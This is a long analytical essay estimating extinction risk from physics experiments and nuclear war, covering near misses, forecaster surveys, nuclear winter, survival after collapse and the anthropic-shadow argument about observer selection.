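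No bomb could heat enough air to that temperature, which is roughly a thousand times that of a fission bomb's core. Heating the ball of air considered in the report, 57 metres in radius, would take all the energy from well over a thousand tonnes of fissile material, while the bomb tested in 1945 contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a larger fireball, the escaping radiation would also take more energy from the electrons it hit, cooling the air further.

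The three physicists allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they wanted more work done because the argument was complex and the experimental data were thin. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. They calculated that igniting even an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the real one would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

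### Castle Bravo

The mistake behind the Castle Bravo test concerned most of the bomb's lithium. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, only 40% of it was lithium-6, which the designers expected to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The rest was lithium-7, the isotope they had discounted, and fast neutrons turned that into tritium too. (The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes that the full explanation of the error was still classified, so this account may be incomplete.)

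The fallout forced the evacuation of 236 Marshall Islanders. It also contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died that September. Their boat had been 14 miles outside the official danger area, which the American navy then made ten times larger.

Nielsen is glad that physicists made their mistake about lithium and not about nitrogen. Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the expected 6 megatons, and an error of that size would have exceeded the smallest margin in the ignition report. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Bravo designers were trying to predict the yield accurately, while the ignition report used deliberately pessimistic assumptions. But such assumptions only protect against errors in the reactions a calculation includes, and the Bravo designers had left one out. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did check other reactions, including those between nitrogen and protons, and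 found that they would add little. Their best protection against a reaction they hadn't thought of was that real bombs fell far short of the dangerous temperature.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues put their warning about unsound arguments into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

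When P(X given A) is very small, nearly all the risk comes from the second half of the formula. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is an extreme example. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the collider would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in a billion chance of disaster if it is. The second half of the formula is then 10^−3 × 10^−9, or 10^−12. That risk is tiny, but it is 10^28 times Mangano's figure, which therefore has almost no effect on the total.

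A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They also examine a safety calculation for the Brookhaven collider that took about 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower than calculated, but a risk of 10^−40 is already so close to zero that this would make almost no difference.

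The remedy is to have several independent arguments. If three such arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. This figure doesn't hold if the arguments share a mistake, so three calculations from the same theory add less assurance than they seem to. The case for a near-zero risk from electricity does well by this standard. It doesn't rely on a long calculation, and people test its main premises every day by standing safely near live wires. Even if we are wrong about how well a modern country would cope without its grid, hundreds of millions of people already live without one.

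We can't rule out an unknown way for electricity to kill everyone. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that, by their reasoning, nobody could safely drop a pencil. They reply that when an act has no plausible way of destroying the world, not doing it seems just as likely to bring disaster, so the two risks cancel out. This argument is a good reason to keep using electricity, but we can't use it to estimate the size of the risk.

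Suppose there is a 1 in a million chance that we have overlooked some way for electricity to cause extinction, and that this mechanism, if it exists, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. The risk is then about 1 in a billion a year. Both inputs are guesses, and either could be off by more than a factor of a hundred.

Even a risk of that size would mean only about eight expected deaths a year, while shocks and electrical fires kill more than 15,000 people a year in India alone.

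## Nuclear weapons: the chance of a large war and the chance that it kills everyone

A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people within hours and then cut the food supply of everyone else, whereas electrical accidents mostly kill people one at a time. The annual risk of extinction is again the rate of large nuclear war multiplied by its lethality, meaning the chance that such a war kills everyone. For example, a rate of 1% a year and a lethality of 1% give a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1% over a century. Published estimates of the rate vary a good deal, and estimates of the lethality vary far more.

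Both factors have to describe the same kind of war. A war that kills ten million people is more likely than one in which Russia and the United States fire thousands of warheads, but much less likely to kill everyone. Many published rates cover any use of a nuclear weapon, and most such uses might stay small. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* (Vasco Grilo, 2024) uses forecasts from the website Metaculus. Metaculus users gave a 29% chance of a nuclear detonation in war before 2050, or 1.3% a year. They also gave an 11% chance of more than 1,000 detonations, given at least one that killed someone. Multiplying 1.3% by 11% gives about 0.14% a year for a war of over 1,000 detonations.

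### Official estimates from the Cold War

American officials and their advisers began estimating the chance of a large war early in the Cold War. *War likelihood estimates (USG and insurance)* (ajj, 2022) collects the public estimates and traces each to a document. The highest, 10% a year, comes from a 1953 article on war-damage insurance by Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the RAND Corporation. A 1972 report for the Office of Civil Defense gives estimates from 1970. The median was 0.5% a year among the Joint Chiefs of Staff and 1% in the Office of Civil Defense. In both groups the mean was twice the median, which suggests a few people gave much higher figures. By 1983, a planning guide from FEMA, the federal emergency agency, put the chance at 0.1% a year or less.

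All of these figures were judgements, and they didn't match the danger very closely. For example, FEMA's low figure dates from the year of one of the most serious false alarms of the Cold War.

President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. If we take the lower figure and assume that the rest of the Cold War carried no risk at all, the average over the 38 years from 1953 to 1991 is still about 1% a year. But ajj notes that James Scouras, who discusses Kennedy's remark in a 2021 book on nuclear risk, doubts that anyone should use it so uncritically. More recently, the insurance market Lloyd's of London gave odds of 1 in 910 a year for a war that devastated every principal city in the United States, Russia and China. (Lloyd's does not insure that risk.)

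### Four near misses

On 27 October 1962, the crews of American destroyers near Cuba dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost radio contact, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought a war might already have started and wanted to fire. According to 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons*, Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, was on board by chance and refused to authorise the launch. The Latecomer's *Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible* describes the risk of escalation as exceptionally high, but says that secrecy and conflicting accounts make it hard to know how close many such incidents came to war. If Savitsky had fired, Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond to the loss of a ship.

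On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the command in Colorado that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. Someone had fed a training scenario into the live warning system. Fighter jets and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and within about six minutes they judged the alarm false.

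On 3 June 1980, the displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed a few incoming missiles and then hundreds. Crews started their engines. Again the satellites and radars had detected nothing. A faulty computer chip costing 46 cents had put 2s into messages that should have contained only 0s. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, later described a call at three in the morning that told him of 2,200 missiles. He was about to wake President Carter when another call cancelled the warning. (Writers usually date this story to 1979, but that alarm came in mid-morning Washington time, so June 1980 fits better.)

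On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. If Petrov had reported an attack, the Soviet leaders would have had a few minutes to decide how to respond, and ground radars would have shown nothing during that time.

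In the three false alarms, officers had a second kind of sensor that could contradict the first, and they had a reason to doubt the warning before they checked. That reason is weaker in a crisis, so a false alarm that officers dismissed in a quiet week in 1979 might have led to a war in October 1962. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a warning is 1,000 times more likely if an attack is under way than if it isn't. On a quiet day the starting odds of an attack might be one to a million, and by Bayes' rule the warning raises them to one to a thousand. If the starting odds during a crisis are one to a thousand, the same warning makes them even.

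### From near misses to an annual rate

Incident models estimate how often a mistake would lead to war. In outline, they multiply the number of incidents per year by the chance that an incident gets past every check. That chance is the product of the chances that the officers on duty, the other sensors and the leaders with authority to launch each fail to stop it.

The best-known model of this kind, by Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler in 2013, covers only accidental war between the United States and Russia. Its median estimate is 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold range, according to Rethink Priorities, a research group that reviewed the evidence in 2019. Historians can count declassified false alarms fairly well, but no known false alarm has led to a nuclear launch.

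The same review cites a 2018 list of eighteen close calls caused by accidents, about one every four years since 1945. If each had a 1% chance of causing a war, the rate would be about 0.25% a year, and if each had a 10% chance, it would be 2.5%. The list adds almost nothing to an estimate based only on the years without a large nuclear war, because it contains the same absence of war. None of the eighteen led to war, so Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 20 chance, or about 1.2% a year, and the rule gives about the same figure from the years alone. Near misses are informative only when we also know something about the checks, such as how often two independent sensors fail together.

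Some people conclude from these incidents that we have been lucky many times, while others conclude that the safeguards work, since so many of the incidents ended with officers finding no other sign of an attack. Rethink Priorities leans slightly towards the second view but calls this very weak evidence. The answer may differ from case to case. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through three of its four arming steps before it hit the ground. Luck seems to have played a larger part there than in 1980, when several systems contradicted the faulty one. However, the 1961 bomb would have exploded on American soil, with no attacker for the United States to strike back at.

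### Surveys and forecasts

Williams, Karger and colleagues (*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, 2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting political events. They asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters, or roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year. A sample of the American public gave 10%. The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

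The participants also estimated how particular events would change the risk. The median participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple it. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and an invasion would roughly double the forecast risk. An accidental nuclear explosion, like the one that nearly happened in North Carolina, would not change the median forecast.

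A later article about the survey, which was presented at a seminar listed as the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, gives the same medians. The forecasts therefore predate February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired. In October 2026 a commission of 37 experts convened by *The Lancet* ranked nuclear war and the malicious use of AI highest among 17 threats to health up to 2100. It ranked them by years of healthy life lost, so the ranking isn't an estimate of extinction risk. Benton (2026) qualifies the headline *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* in the article itself, writing that either could end humanity "as we know it".

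Other figures are higher. The Nobel laureate physicist David Gross has suggested roughly 2% a year, which would make a nuclear war more likely than not within 35 years. A 2005 survey of 79 security specialists, conducted for Senator Richard Lugar, found a median estimate of 20% for a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year. No attack came, but someone who gives a 20% chance should expect that result four times out of five. An article by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours puts the typical estimate for a nuclear war of any size at between 0.25% and 2.5% a year, and its author thinks anything over 1% is a little too high for an average year.

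The individual forecasts behind these medians vary widely. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), researchers brought 36 experts and skilled forecasters to three workshops and gave them hypothetical crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance of escalation to each successive level: a larger battle, a nuclear alert, a nuclear explosion in the region, an American nuclear response and an attack on an American state. In one scenario involving China, their estimates for the last outcome differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis restarted every second, one participant's figures implied an all-out nuclear war after about eleven seconds, while another's implied one after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

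Multiplying probabilities explains part of this. If each of five steps has a 10% chance, the whole sequence has a 1 in 100,000 chance, but at 1% per step it has a 1 in 10 billion chance. Nobody has enough experience of nuclear crises to know which is closer. The participants also disagreed about the most likely route to war, and their expertise was unrelated to how high or low their estimates were. But the Carnegie researchers asked about particular crises. Estimates of a yearly rate may be steadier, because forecasters can at least start from eight decades without a nuclear attack.

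An annual probability of 0.05% to 0.5% seems reasonable for a nuclear war that kills tens of millions of people. Most higher estimates are for smaller or undefined events.

### Nuclear winter

Blast, burns and radiation could kill hundreds of millions of people but couldn't reach everyone. Extinction would require something that spreads much further than the explosions, and smoke is the leading candidate.

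Nuclear explosions over cities would start fires. Where there was enough to burn, the fires could merge into a firestorm, with a column of hot air that carried soot upwards. Rain and gravity remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years, because it is above the rain and the air hardly mixes vertically. Sunlight would heat the dark soot and make it rise further, and winds would spread it around the world. Less sunlight would reach the ground, so land would cool quickly, rainfall would drop and harvests would fail, even in countries that had stayed out of the war.

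In June 2025 the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review of this science that Congress had asked for. The committee set out four cases for researchers to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It assumed that each side would use only half its stockpile, and it criticised older studies for assuming tens of thousands of high-yield weapons, more than now exist. The committee ran no models of its own, didn't estimate the consequences of the four cases, and left out radioactive fallout.

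The National Academies committee thought scientists understood the climate fairly well, and that much of the uncertainty lay in earlier stages, in what would burn and how much soot would rise. Modern cities contain different materials from those that burned in 1945, and no one knows how a district already flattened by blast would burn. The committee was also very unsure about the last stage, which depends on how people would behave. The uncertainty accumulates with each stage.

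The main scientific dispute is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Two research groups have modelled a war in which India and Pakistan explode 100 bombs of 15 kilotons each, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Alan Robock, Brian Toon and their colleagues found that the world would cool by 1 to 2°C for three to ten years. Jon Reisner's group at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, found cooling of 0 to 0.5°C, mostly near the poles. Grilo converts both results to a common scale and finds that the groups' estimates of soot reaching the stratosphere per kiloton differ by a factor of nearly 70.

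In the debate over nuclear winter, critics of each side point to its motives. Ross (2025) argues in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate* that scientists at the weapons laboratories have an institutional interest in playing down nuclear winter, because it would make a first strike suicidal even if nobody fired back. Robock and Toon believe that fear of nuclear winter helps prevent war. 80,000 Hours finds each group's criticisms of the other plausible, but the groups' motives aren't evidence of how much soot a burning city produces.

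Toon is still at the pessimistic end in CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), an announcement for a lecture in October 2026. He suggests that explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that the changed climate and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many, "approaching the population of the planet". *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) describes a finding by the climate scientist Zhihong Zhuo and colleagues that a fairly small war between those countries could damage the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia. That would expose crops and people to more ultraviolet light as the smoke cleared. A United Nations panel should publish its own assessment in 2027.

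A 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues estimated how much food the world could produce after nuclear wars that put different amounts of soot into the atmosphere. In the worst case, a war between the United States and Russia produced 150 million tonnes of soot. The world could then produce about 1,080 kilocalories per person a day, slightly less than a body uses at rest, even if people shared food equally, wasted none and ate the crops now fed to animals. With 47 million tonnes, the figure was 2,380, enough to live on. In the worst case, famine would kill more than five billion people but leave over a billion alive.

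If everyone got an equal share of 1,080 kilocalories a day, everyone would slowly starve, but food is shared unequally in real famines. Grilo points to the same study's figures for Australia, where output of major crops and fish would be higher than normal in the second year even with 150 million tonnes of soot. All the National Academies' war scenarios are set in the Northern Hemisphere, so Australia and New Zealand would probably also escape most of the direct damage.

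### Survival after a collapse

If a nuclear winter killed most people, the rest would have to live without modern farming, trade or government. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez examines whether they could. Rodriguez looks at disasters that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of humanity. The 90% case involves a nuclear winter and leaves 800 million survivors. The 99.99% case adds something like biological weapons to a more severe winter and leaves 800,000. Rodriguez considers extinction within a generation "very unlikely" in the 90% case and "fairly unlikely" in the 99.99% case.

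The food and other supplies left by the dead might last survivors from a year to a decade, which Rodriguez calls a grace period, and the worst of the cooling would pass within about ten years. Before these supplies ran out, people would have to learn to farm or fish without fuel and fertiliser. Between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers, but others might not learn in time. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in a part of the Arctic where Inuit had lived for centuries, because they didn't know how to hunt there.

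Rodriguez puts the smallest population that could recover at between 100 and 1,000 people, and thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when the initial disaster cuts the population to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. A disaster that left 80,000 survivors would have killed 99,999 of every 100,000 people.

Rodriguez also calculates how unlikely it is that scattered groups would all die out. Suppose eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99% risk, the chance would be 45%, but it is hard to see why such large groups would nearly always die out.

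Rodriguez acknowledges that the weak point is the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. A nuclear winter would hit every group in the same years, and so would a pandemic. Even a 1% chance of something killing all the groups together would be thirty times the 1 in 3,000 estimate. Still, the effects would be uneven, and people on a temperate coast could fish while those inland starved. Fallout would also vary by place, and Rodriguez doesn't expect it to kill everyone or lower fertility enough to threaten extinction. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could bring down food, water, power and financial systems far from the explosions. This makes collapse more likely, but Rodriguez's argument already assumes a collapse.

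The argument covers only the fairly direct consequences of one disaster. A second disaster, or centuries of stagnation that ended badly, would need a separate estimate.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most systematic attempt to estimate the probability of both nuclear catastrophe and extinction is a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. They made forecasts first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's written arguments. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so the organisers rewarded participants partly for predicting what the others would forecast and for writing explanations that made others more accurate.

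A nuclear catastrophe was defined as nuclear weapons killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any case in which fewer than 5,000 people survived. The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and 13 nuclear experts at the end of the tournament. The last column divides the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure to estimate roughly how likely a catastrophe would be to cause extinction.

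| Forecasters and period | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied lethality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.5% | 0.001% | 0.2% |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 1.83% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear experts, by 2030 | 1% | 0.02% | 2% |
| Nuclear experts, by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% | 3.5% |
| Nuclear experts, by 2100 | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |

(Dividing one median by another doesn't give the lethality that any particular person had in mind.)

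The experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is twice the superforecasters', but their estimate of the chance of extinction is over seven times as high. The institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. In their written arguments, some participants thought that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Participants also disagreed about the base rate. Most put it at zero, since the 1945 bombings fell far short of the threshold. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years, and one team reported that such choices could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

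The implied lethality rises with time in both groups, perhaps because participants expected larger arsenals or deadlier weapons later in the century. According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters give about a 10% chance that the world will have more than 500,000 warheads by 2075, compared with about 12,000 now. But people find it hard to tell very small probabilities apart, and a forecaster who wrote 0.001% for 2030 may have just moved the decimal point for the later dates.

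Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill over 10% of humanity by 2050, or about 0.065% a year. Those in the 2024 survey gave a 1% chance of at least ten million deaths by 2045, or about 0.05% a year. Ten million is just over a thousandth of humanity, so the smaller disaster should be more likely, yet it got the lower annual figure. The samples and dates were different, but superforecasters' medians for probabilities this low are clearly not accurate to within a factor of two.

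### Six in a trillion or 3.6 in a million

The superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% by 2050 implies an annual extinction risk of about 3.6 in a million. Grilo's annual estimate is 5.9 in a trillion, about 600,000 times lower.

Grilo starts with the 1.31% annual chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war. If that happens, he estimates a 4.22% chance that so much soot reaches the stratosphere that the world can't grow enough food for everyone, even if it is shared equally. He puts the chance that such a shortage kills everyone at one in a million. Multiplying the three gives 5.5 in ten billion a year. Separately, he uses the death tolls of past wars to estimate that the annual chance of any war causing extinction is 6.4 in a hundred trillion. His final figure is the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product.

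He and the superforecasters hardly disagree about how often a catastrophe will happen. The first two numbers in his calculation imply a 0.055% annual chance of a global food shortage, close to the superforecasters' 0.065% for the death of a tenth of humanity, a different event of similar scale. Nearly all of the gap between their extinction estimates comes from his lethality of one in a million, which is about 5,500 times lower than the superforecasters' implied 0.5%, and from averaging with past wars, which lowers his result by another factor of 93.

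The one-in-a-million figure comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. A commenter on Grilo's post objects that this is the risk to a species in an ordinary year, not during a famine. Taken literally, the figure would mean that a nuclear winter was no more dangerous to humanity than an ordinary year is to a typical mammal species. Grilo replies that humans are normally much safer than other mammals, and that a severe food shortage would raise our risk to theirs. The estimate rests on this analogy and could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

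A guess by Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on nuclear winter, gives him better support. Oman put the chance of extinction after 150 million tonnes of soot at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. If we use that range instead of Grilo's one in a million, and leave out the past wars, the risk is between 5.5 and 55 in a billion a year. This probably overstates the risk on Oman's view, since his guess was for 150 million tonnes and Grilo's food shortages begin at 84 million. It is still at least 65 times lower than the superforecasters' figure, even though Oman comes from the more pessimistic school of climate modelling.

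The averaging is harder to defend. If you are equally confident in two models, your probability should be the ordinary average of theirs, just as the chance of drawing a black ball from one of two bags, chosen by coin toss, is the average of the chances for each bag. The ordinary average here is 2.8 in ten billion, nearly 50 times Grilo's result, because a very low estimate can pull the geometric mean he used down almost without limit. His estimate from past wars, which combines 111 statistical models, is also fragile. A single model he cites, by the researcher Stephen Clare, gives 1 in 10,000 a year, over a billion times higher. Nearly all the wars in the record involved no nuclear weapons, so the estimate depends on how each model's curve behaves far beyond any war that has happened.

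Another commenter asks whether anyone could make 170 billion independent predictions of this kind and be wrong only once. Grilo answers that complexity alone doesn't make an outcome likely, and that nobody thinks a person might grow to ten metres. But we have measured billions of people, while we have never observed a large nuclear war. As with the collider calculations, a small chance that the model is badly wrong would outweigh the modelled risk. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, and the true risk in that case is one in a million a year, the possibility of error alone contributes about 170 times Grilo's total.

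For these reasons his figure is too low to serve as a degree of belief. The superforecasters' figure is easier to accept, but mainly as an allowance for causes nobody has thought of, because no one has described in detail how a nuclear war would kill the last few million people. Grilo and Rodriguez argue persuasively that smoke and famine probably wouldn't kill them.

The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on the same post, agrees that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly and thinks Toby Ord's estimates are too high. He worries more that a state with a secret biological arsenal might release all of it during an all-out war, when other countries could do little to defend themselves. Grilo asked for evidence of this, and there is little public evidence. But if a catastrophic war had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to extinction this way, that would add about 5.5 in a hundred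 million to the annual risk, some 9,000 times Grilo's estimate of the total annual risk.

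## The argument that survivors cannot observe extinction

The rule of three treats years without a catastrophe like operations without a death. But a surgeon can record a patient's death, whereas nobody would be left to record human extinction. Some writers conclude that our survival so far provides no evidence about how likely extinction was.

### The premises

The argument has five steps:

1. No one can observe their own extinction.
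2. So anyone who checks whether humanity has survived will find that it has, however high the risk was.
3. This finding is therefore certain whether the risk was high or low.
4. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally probable under two hypotheses leaves the odds between them unchanged.
5. So our survival is no evidence that the risk was low.

Extinction leaves no witnesses, so anyone alive in 2026 is bound to find that humanity survived. The difficult step is treating survival as certain for that reason. Eight decades without extinction look like strong evidence against a steady risk of 10% a year, but if we consider only what living people could find, they fit that risk as well as no risk at all. The rule of three then sets no limit on extinction risk, however long the record is.

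Evidence about extinction is limited because someone must exist to collect it. This limit is an observer-selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, write that estimates based on Earth's long survival give "a false sense of security". They suggest that Earth could have survived this long even if cosmic disasters sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, because it might just have been extremely lucky. Sandberg, in *Observer selection effects*, points out that nearly all species have died out, while our ancestors survived at least five mass extinctions. He writes that it would be a mistake to expect the same luck in future because "past success is no evidence for future success".

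*Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) argues that the selection effect explains why we should not expect to observe a lifeless world, but that it does not settle whether the existence of life is evidence.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Some people conclude from the selection effect that survivors' records contain fewer disasters than the true rate implies. Others draw the stronger conclusion that survival carries no information about the rate.

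Sandberg illustrates the weak one with a story from the Second World War. Engineers counted the bullet holes in returning aircraft to decide where to add armour. The statistician Abraham Wald advised them to armour the places without holes, because planes hit there had not come back. Treating the returning planes as typical would have been survivorship bias, the error of assuming that cases that passed a filter are typical of all cases. The same error may affect lists of past technologies that turned out to be safe. Someone who knows how the filter works can correct a biased record, and the holes were still useful because they showed where a plane could take a hit and keep flying.

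A fishing net with six-inch holes is a closer analogy for the strong conclusion. The net catches only fish longer than six inches, whether or not the pond is full of smaller ones, so the catch is no evidence about the smaller fish.

### The factor of 5.5

The astronomer Ćirković (2007) proposed a simple model of the bias in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, and Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) developed it further in *Anthropic Shadow*. Let P be the chance that a huge disaster, such as a supervolcanic eruption, happened during a given past period, and let Q be the chance that humanity survives such a disaster, or one minus its lethality.

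There are three possible histories. With probability 1 − P there is no disaster, and people exist today. With probability PQ the disaster happens and humanity survives it, so people exist today and can find its traces. With probability P(1 − Q) it kills everyone, and nobody exists to look. Among the histories that contain people today, the share with a disaster in them is

PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

This share is smaller than P unless every disaster is survivable. To see how much smaller, divide P by it:

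overconfidence factor = (1 − P + PQ)/Q

The worked example in *Anthropic Shadow* is an eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. The example assumes a 50% chance of such an eruption in a million years of human evolution (P = 0.5) and a 10% chance that humanity survives it (Q = 0.1).

Suppose there are 1,000 planets like ours. An eruption occurs on 500 of them, and people survive on only 50 of those 500. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, 50 of which have traces of an eruption. If their inhabitants pooled their records, they would find eruptions in 1 history out of 11, or about 9%, although the true chance was 50%. The true chance is 5.5 times the rate in the pooled records, and the formula gives the same answer: (1 − 0.5 + 0.05)/0.1 = 5.5.

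The bias grows quickly as the disaster becomes deadlier. The table keeps P at 0.5 and changes only Q.

| Chance of surviving the disaster (Q) | Share of survivors' histories with a disaster | Overconfidence factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 50.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 500.5 |

As Q approaches zero, the top of the fraction approaches 1 − P while the bottom approaches zero, so the factor grows without limit. When Q is exactly zero, no survivor finds a past disaster, whether P was 1% or 99%. Ćirković and colleagues therefore move from a model of the weak conclusion to the strong conclusion that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity.

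The factor also depends on P. If Q is 0.1, the factor is 1.9 when the disaster has a 90% chance of happening and 9.9 when it has a 1% chance. The factor cannot exceed 1/Q. The bias is therefore largest for disasters that are both rare and deadly.

The calculation compares only histories that contain survivors. It ignores how many planets had survivors, which Thomas (2024) considers a serious mistake, as he argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Ćirković and colleagues also sketch a model with several possible disasters, in which they do count the existence of observers as evidence. In that model, finding no disasters is evidence that their rate is low.

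### Catastrophes missing from our past

The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes we could not find in our own history because they would have prevented our existence. *None Dare Call Them Catastrophes* (Ćirković, 2008) gives the example of a 20-kilometre asteroid. Geologists will never find traces of one that hit Earth in the last million years, because we would not be here if one had. But one could still hit us in future.

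Whether anyone is alive to observe a past catastrophe depends on its date as well as its size. The asteroid that struck about 65 million years ago, at the end of the age of the dinosaurs, was 10 to 20 kilometres across, and life has had time to recover from it. Recovery from a mass extinction can take tens of millions of years, so an equally large impact much closer to the present would probably have left no one to study it. Hardly any known craters are both very large and recent, which is consistent with this effect but also with very large impacts simply being rare.

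According to Ćirković and colleagues, the anthropic shadow affects estimates of a hazard if it could have destroyed our ancestors, scientists don't understand it well, and they judge its frequency mainly from Earth's own record. Evidence from beyond Earth can reduce this bias. Astronomers can count asteroids with telescopes and observe exploding stars in other galaxies. The Moon keeps its craters longer than Earth does, but scientists have dated few of them, and most of the large ones formed during a bombardment about four billion years ago.

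One safety argument for particle colliders was that the Moon had survived billions of years of cosmic rays. Sandberg replies that if a cosmic ray had made a nearby body collapse, the energy released would probably have sterilised the whole solar system, including Earth. The Moon may therefore be too close for the argument to avoid observer selection. The argument from exploding stars is less vulnerable to this problem, because we could see a distant star destroyed and still be here.

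### A bound from Earth's late formation

Vacuum decay is harder to check from a distance. In this hypothetical disaster, empty space somewhere drops to a lower-energy state, and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Nobody could see it coming, because light from the destruction would arrive at the same time as the destruction. Seeing stars still shine is therefore not evidence that vacuum decay is rare.

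Tegmark and Bostrom avoid this selection effect by considering when Earth formed. If vacuum decay were common, it would have destroyed most regions of space early on, so most observers would live on planets that formed early enough to produce them before that happened.

Suppose a sterilising event strikes each region once every billion years on average. The chance that a region is still untouched after t billion years is then e^(−t), so a region is only e^(−4), or about 1.8%, as likely to last 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang as 5.1 billion. Observers on planets that formed at the later date would be correspondingly rare. Yet Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, later than most habitable planets in the estimates that Tegmark and Bostrom use.

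They combine those estimates with different rates of sterilisation to calculate the chance that an observer's planet would have formed as late as Earth or later. That chance is below 5% if the average time between sterilising events is less than 2.5 billion years, and below 0.1% if it is less than 1.1 billion. They conclude that such events happen at most about once every billion years.

The calculation doesn't require knowing how long intelligence takes to evolve. A planet that forms at time t and needs a further s years to produce observers must escape catastrophe for t + s years. The chance of that is the chance of escaping for t years multiplied by the chance of escaping for another s. If s has the same distribution on early and late planets, the second factor affects both equally and cancels out.

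The bound depends on the planet-formation estimates and on the assumption that the rate of sterilisation is roughly constant. Tegmark and Bostrom think better figures would change it only modestly. They also treat Earth as a random draw from the planets that have observers. This applies the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which means reasoning as if you were drawn at random from the observers in the actual world.

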